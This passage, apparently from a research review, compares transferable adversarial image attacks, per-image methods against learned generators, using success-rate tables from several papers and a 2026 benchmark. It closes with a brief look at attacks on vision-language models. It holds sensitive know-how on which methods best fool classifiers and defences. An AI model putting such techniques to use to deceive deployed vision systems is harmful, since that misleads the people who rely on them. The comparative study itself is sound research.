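The test against TTP compares two complete attacks with different losses, so it can't show what the mapping contributes. Combining results from several papers comes closer. The per-image figures below are Zhao, Liu and Larson's after 300 steps. The generators are the design of Poursaeed and colleagues, trained with cross-entropy, and TTP. Their results come from Naseer and colleagues, except those for Inception-v3, which come from Chen and colleagues:

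| Surrogate and victim | Per-image, cross-entropy | Per-image, raw score | Generator, cross-entropy | Generator, TTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 42.6% | 72.5% | 71.7% | 81.6% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 43.7% | 47.9% | 68.7% |
| VGG to DenseNet-121 | 0.1% | 13.2% | 16.2% | 45.8% |
| Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121 | 2.9% | 5.3% | 41.7% | 33.5% |

When both kinds of attack use cross-entropy, the generator beats the per-image attack on every pair, by 16 to 39 points. This is the best available evidence that learning a mapping helps by itself. But on three of the four pairs, changing the per-image attack's loss brings it within 5 points of that generator, so a better loss helps about as much there as a learned mapping. Testing the same generator with the raw-score loss would show whether the two gains add up.

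Inception-v3 is the exception. The per-image attack stays at 5.3% even with the better loss and 300 steps, while an ordinary generator without a pretrained image model reaches 41.7%. A test that uses Inception-v3 as the surrogate will therefore favour generators much more than one that uses ResNet-50. The gap may arise because Inception-v3's gradient at a single image contains a lot that is specific to that network and image, and training a generator on many images averages some of it out. Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are better surrogates because they have skip connections, which carry activations past some of the layers.

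The pairs aren't perfectly matched. The VGG surrogate was VGG-16 for the per-image attacks and VGG-19 for the generators, and the trained copies of the other networks may differ. The per-image attacks also targeted a label assigned to each photograph, while the generators targeted eight or ten fixed classes. This difference had little effect on the raw-score attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, which succeeded 72.5% of the time with assigned labels and 75.9% with TTP's ten classes. An unlikely target can have a much larger effect: in another of Zhao, Liu and Larson's tests, success with the raw score fell from 83.8% to 52.8% when the target changed from the second most likely label for the original photograph to the least likely.

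### Newer targeted attacks in the 2026 benchmark

Per-image attacks have improved a great deal since the ones that Chen and colleagues used as baselines. Wang and colleagues tested recent targeted attacks in their benchmark, giving the per-image ones 300 steps on ResNet-50. These averages cover the seven ordinary victims and leave out ResNet-50:

| Attack | Kind | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Average of seven victims |
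|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | Per-image | 100.0% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 77.6% |
| M3D | Generator | 88.5% | 59.0% | 32.5% | 61.9% |
| Everywhere | Per-image | 99.8% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.0% |
| CFM | Per-image | 99.1% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 47.6% |
| TTP | Generator | 71.1% | 32.8% | 8.0% | 36.6% |
| AIM | Generator | 69.4% | 15.7% | 12.2% | 28.7% |
| Logit | Per-image | 57.2% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% |
| SU | Per-image | 100.0% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 5.4% |

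L2T learns which combination of image alterations to apply at each step. The Everywhere method attacks many small regions of the image at once. CFM mixes the surrogate's activations with those from clean images. M3D trains its generator against two classifiers so that the generator depends less on either one.

L2T transfers about five times as often as Logit and fourteen times as often as SU, the two strongest per-image attacks in the Dual-Flow tests. Those tests therefore provide little evidence of how Dual-Flow would compare with the best per-image attacks. The L2T and Dual-Flow results share only two victim models, Inception-v3 and VGG-16. L2T succeeded on 79.4% and 80.5% of images against them, respectively, with ResNet-50 as the source model. Dual-Flow succeeded on 69.6% and 67.6%, respectively, with ResNet-152 as the source model.

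These figures don't show that L2T transfers better than Dual-Flow, because the two sets of tests used different surrogates and target classes. Logit's success rates against the same two victims were also about twice as high in the benchmark as in the Dual-Flow tests. If L2T's rates fell by the same proportion in the Dual-Flow tests, they would be about 41% and 32%, well below Dual-Flow's. Success rates may not scale like that, but the estimate shows how much they depend on the setting.

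Some of the benchmark's baselines look too weak. Its version of the Logit attack made ResNet-50, the surrogate, predict the target label on only 57.2% of images, and VGG-16 on 22.8%. Zhao, Liu and Larson's version transferred to VGG-16 62.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights, which were trained with heavier data augmentation and make the models more robust. If the benchmark used these weights for its surrogate, that could explain part of the difference.

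Wang and colleagues also don't name the surrogate used to train each generator, though the benchmark's default is ResNet-50. TTP scored 71.1% on ResNet-50 and 71.8% on VGG-16, whereas in Naseer and colleagues' tests a generator trained on ResNet-50 scored 97.0% on that network. So the benchmark's TTP generator was probably trained on another network or on a different copy of ResNet-50. L2T's lead over M3D therefore can't be attributed to optimising each image separately. M3D and TTP are both generators, yet the gap between them is larger than that lead, at 25 points.

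Neither kind of attack did well against most defences. L2T, M3D and TTP all stayed below 4% on four of the five. The exception was HGD, a network designed to remove the perturbation before classification, where L2T reached 86.8% and M3D 80.2%.

### Untargeted attacks in the benchmark

In the untargeted results, the best generators beat many older per-image attacks but not the strongest recent ones. Wang and colleagues include ResNet-50 in their published averages, so the averages below leave it out. CDTP is their name for the generator with the relativistic loss, and LTP is Nakka and Salzmann's feature-level generator:

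| Attack | Kind | Seven ordinary victims | Five defences | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Per-image | 34.3% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| GRA | Per-image | 71.7% | 56.6% | 65.4% |
| CDTP | Generator | 76.7% | 54.3% | 67.4% |
| LTP | Generator | 87.5% | 52.7% | 73.0% |
| MEF | Per-image | 86.7% | 60.3% | 75.7% |
| DRA | Per-image, fine-tuned surrogate | 88.2% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| OPS | Per-image | 96.5% | 82.0% | 90.4% |

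LTP leads momentum alone by 40 points and GRA by 8, and its lead over GRA comes entirely from the ordinary victim models. DRA and LTP are almost level on those models, but DRA does far better on the defences. An attacker can therefore benefit from training on many images without learning a direct mapping.

Comparing LTP with ILA and BFA, two per-image attacks on the surrogate's features, gives a rough check on the role of the loss. ILA takes a finished adversarial example and increases its difference from the clean image at one layer, which is close to LTP's objective. It averages 34.5% over the twelve victims, less than half of LTP's rate. BFA distinguishes features that seem specific to the surrogate from those that other models may share, and averages about 69%. As in the targeted results, the generator does far better than a per-image attack with a similar, simple loss, and a better per-image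 loss removes most of the gap. The benchmark's limit of ten steps may also lower these per-image attacks' success rates.

The other attacks that Wang and colleagues class as generation-based did much worse than LTP:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Average without ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSVA | 68.0% | 90.3% | 57.7% |
| GE-ADVGAN | 68.1% | 90.1% | 50.9% |
| DiffAttack | 92.3% | 51.3% | 44.5% |
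| ADA | 71.7% | 89.4% | 41.8% |
| FAP | 87.0% | 68.4% | 39.2% |

DiffAttack doesn't belong in the category of direct mappings, because it adjusts a diffusion model's internal representation separately for each photograph. Even without it, the category's averages range from 39% to 73%, so a result for one generator is weak evidence about generators in general.

The first two columns again give reason to doubt that every attack used ResNet-50 as its surrogate. Three of the attacks score about 20 points lower on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, when the opposite would be expected if they had trained on ResNet-50. One of the three is dSVA, whose lower score is unsurprising because its usual surrogates are the vision transformers DINO and MAE. LTP scores 99.6% on ResNet-50 and 99.8% on VGG-16, so either could have been its surrogate. Leaving out VGG-16 instead of ResNet-50 wouldn't change LTP's average,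 but the choice of surrogate could still have affected its success on all the other victims.

Such effects can be large, as the results for CDTP show. In the benchmark, CDTP fooled the ViT on 38.3% of images. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* reported 82.1% for CDTP at the same budget when transferring from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer. This 44-point difference is larger than CDTP's lead over momentum in the benchmark.

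### Vision-language models

All the victim models discussed so far choose from a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models process both images and text, and can describe a photograph or answer questions about it. Wang and colleagues review attacks on these models but leave those attacks out of the benchmark, and they report no success rates for comparing learned mappings with per-image attacks on captioning or classification.

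They attribute transfer between vision-language models to contrastive training, which places matching images and texts close together in a shared representation. Their example, VLATTACK, searches for changes to each image and its text together, so it is closer to a per-image attack than to a generator. A shared representation could help both kinds of attack, because a pattern found using one image encoder might also shift the representation in another. The results on image classifiers therefore don't show which kind would be better at changing a caption.
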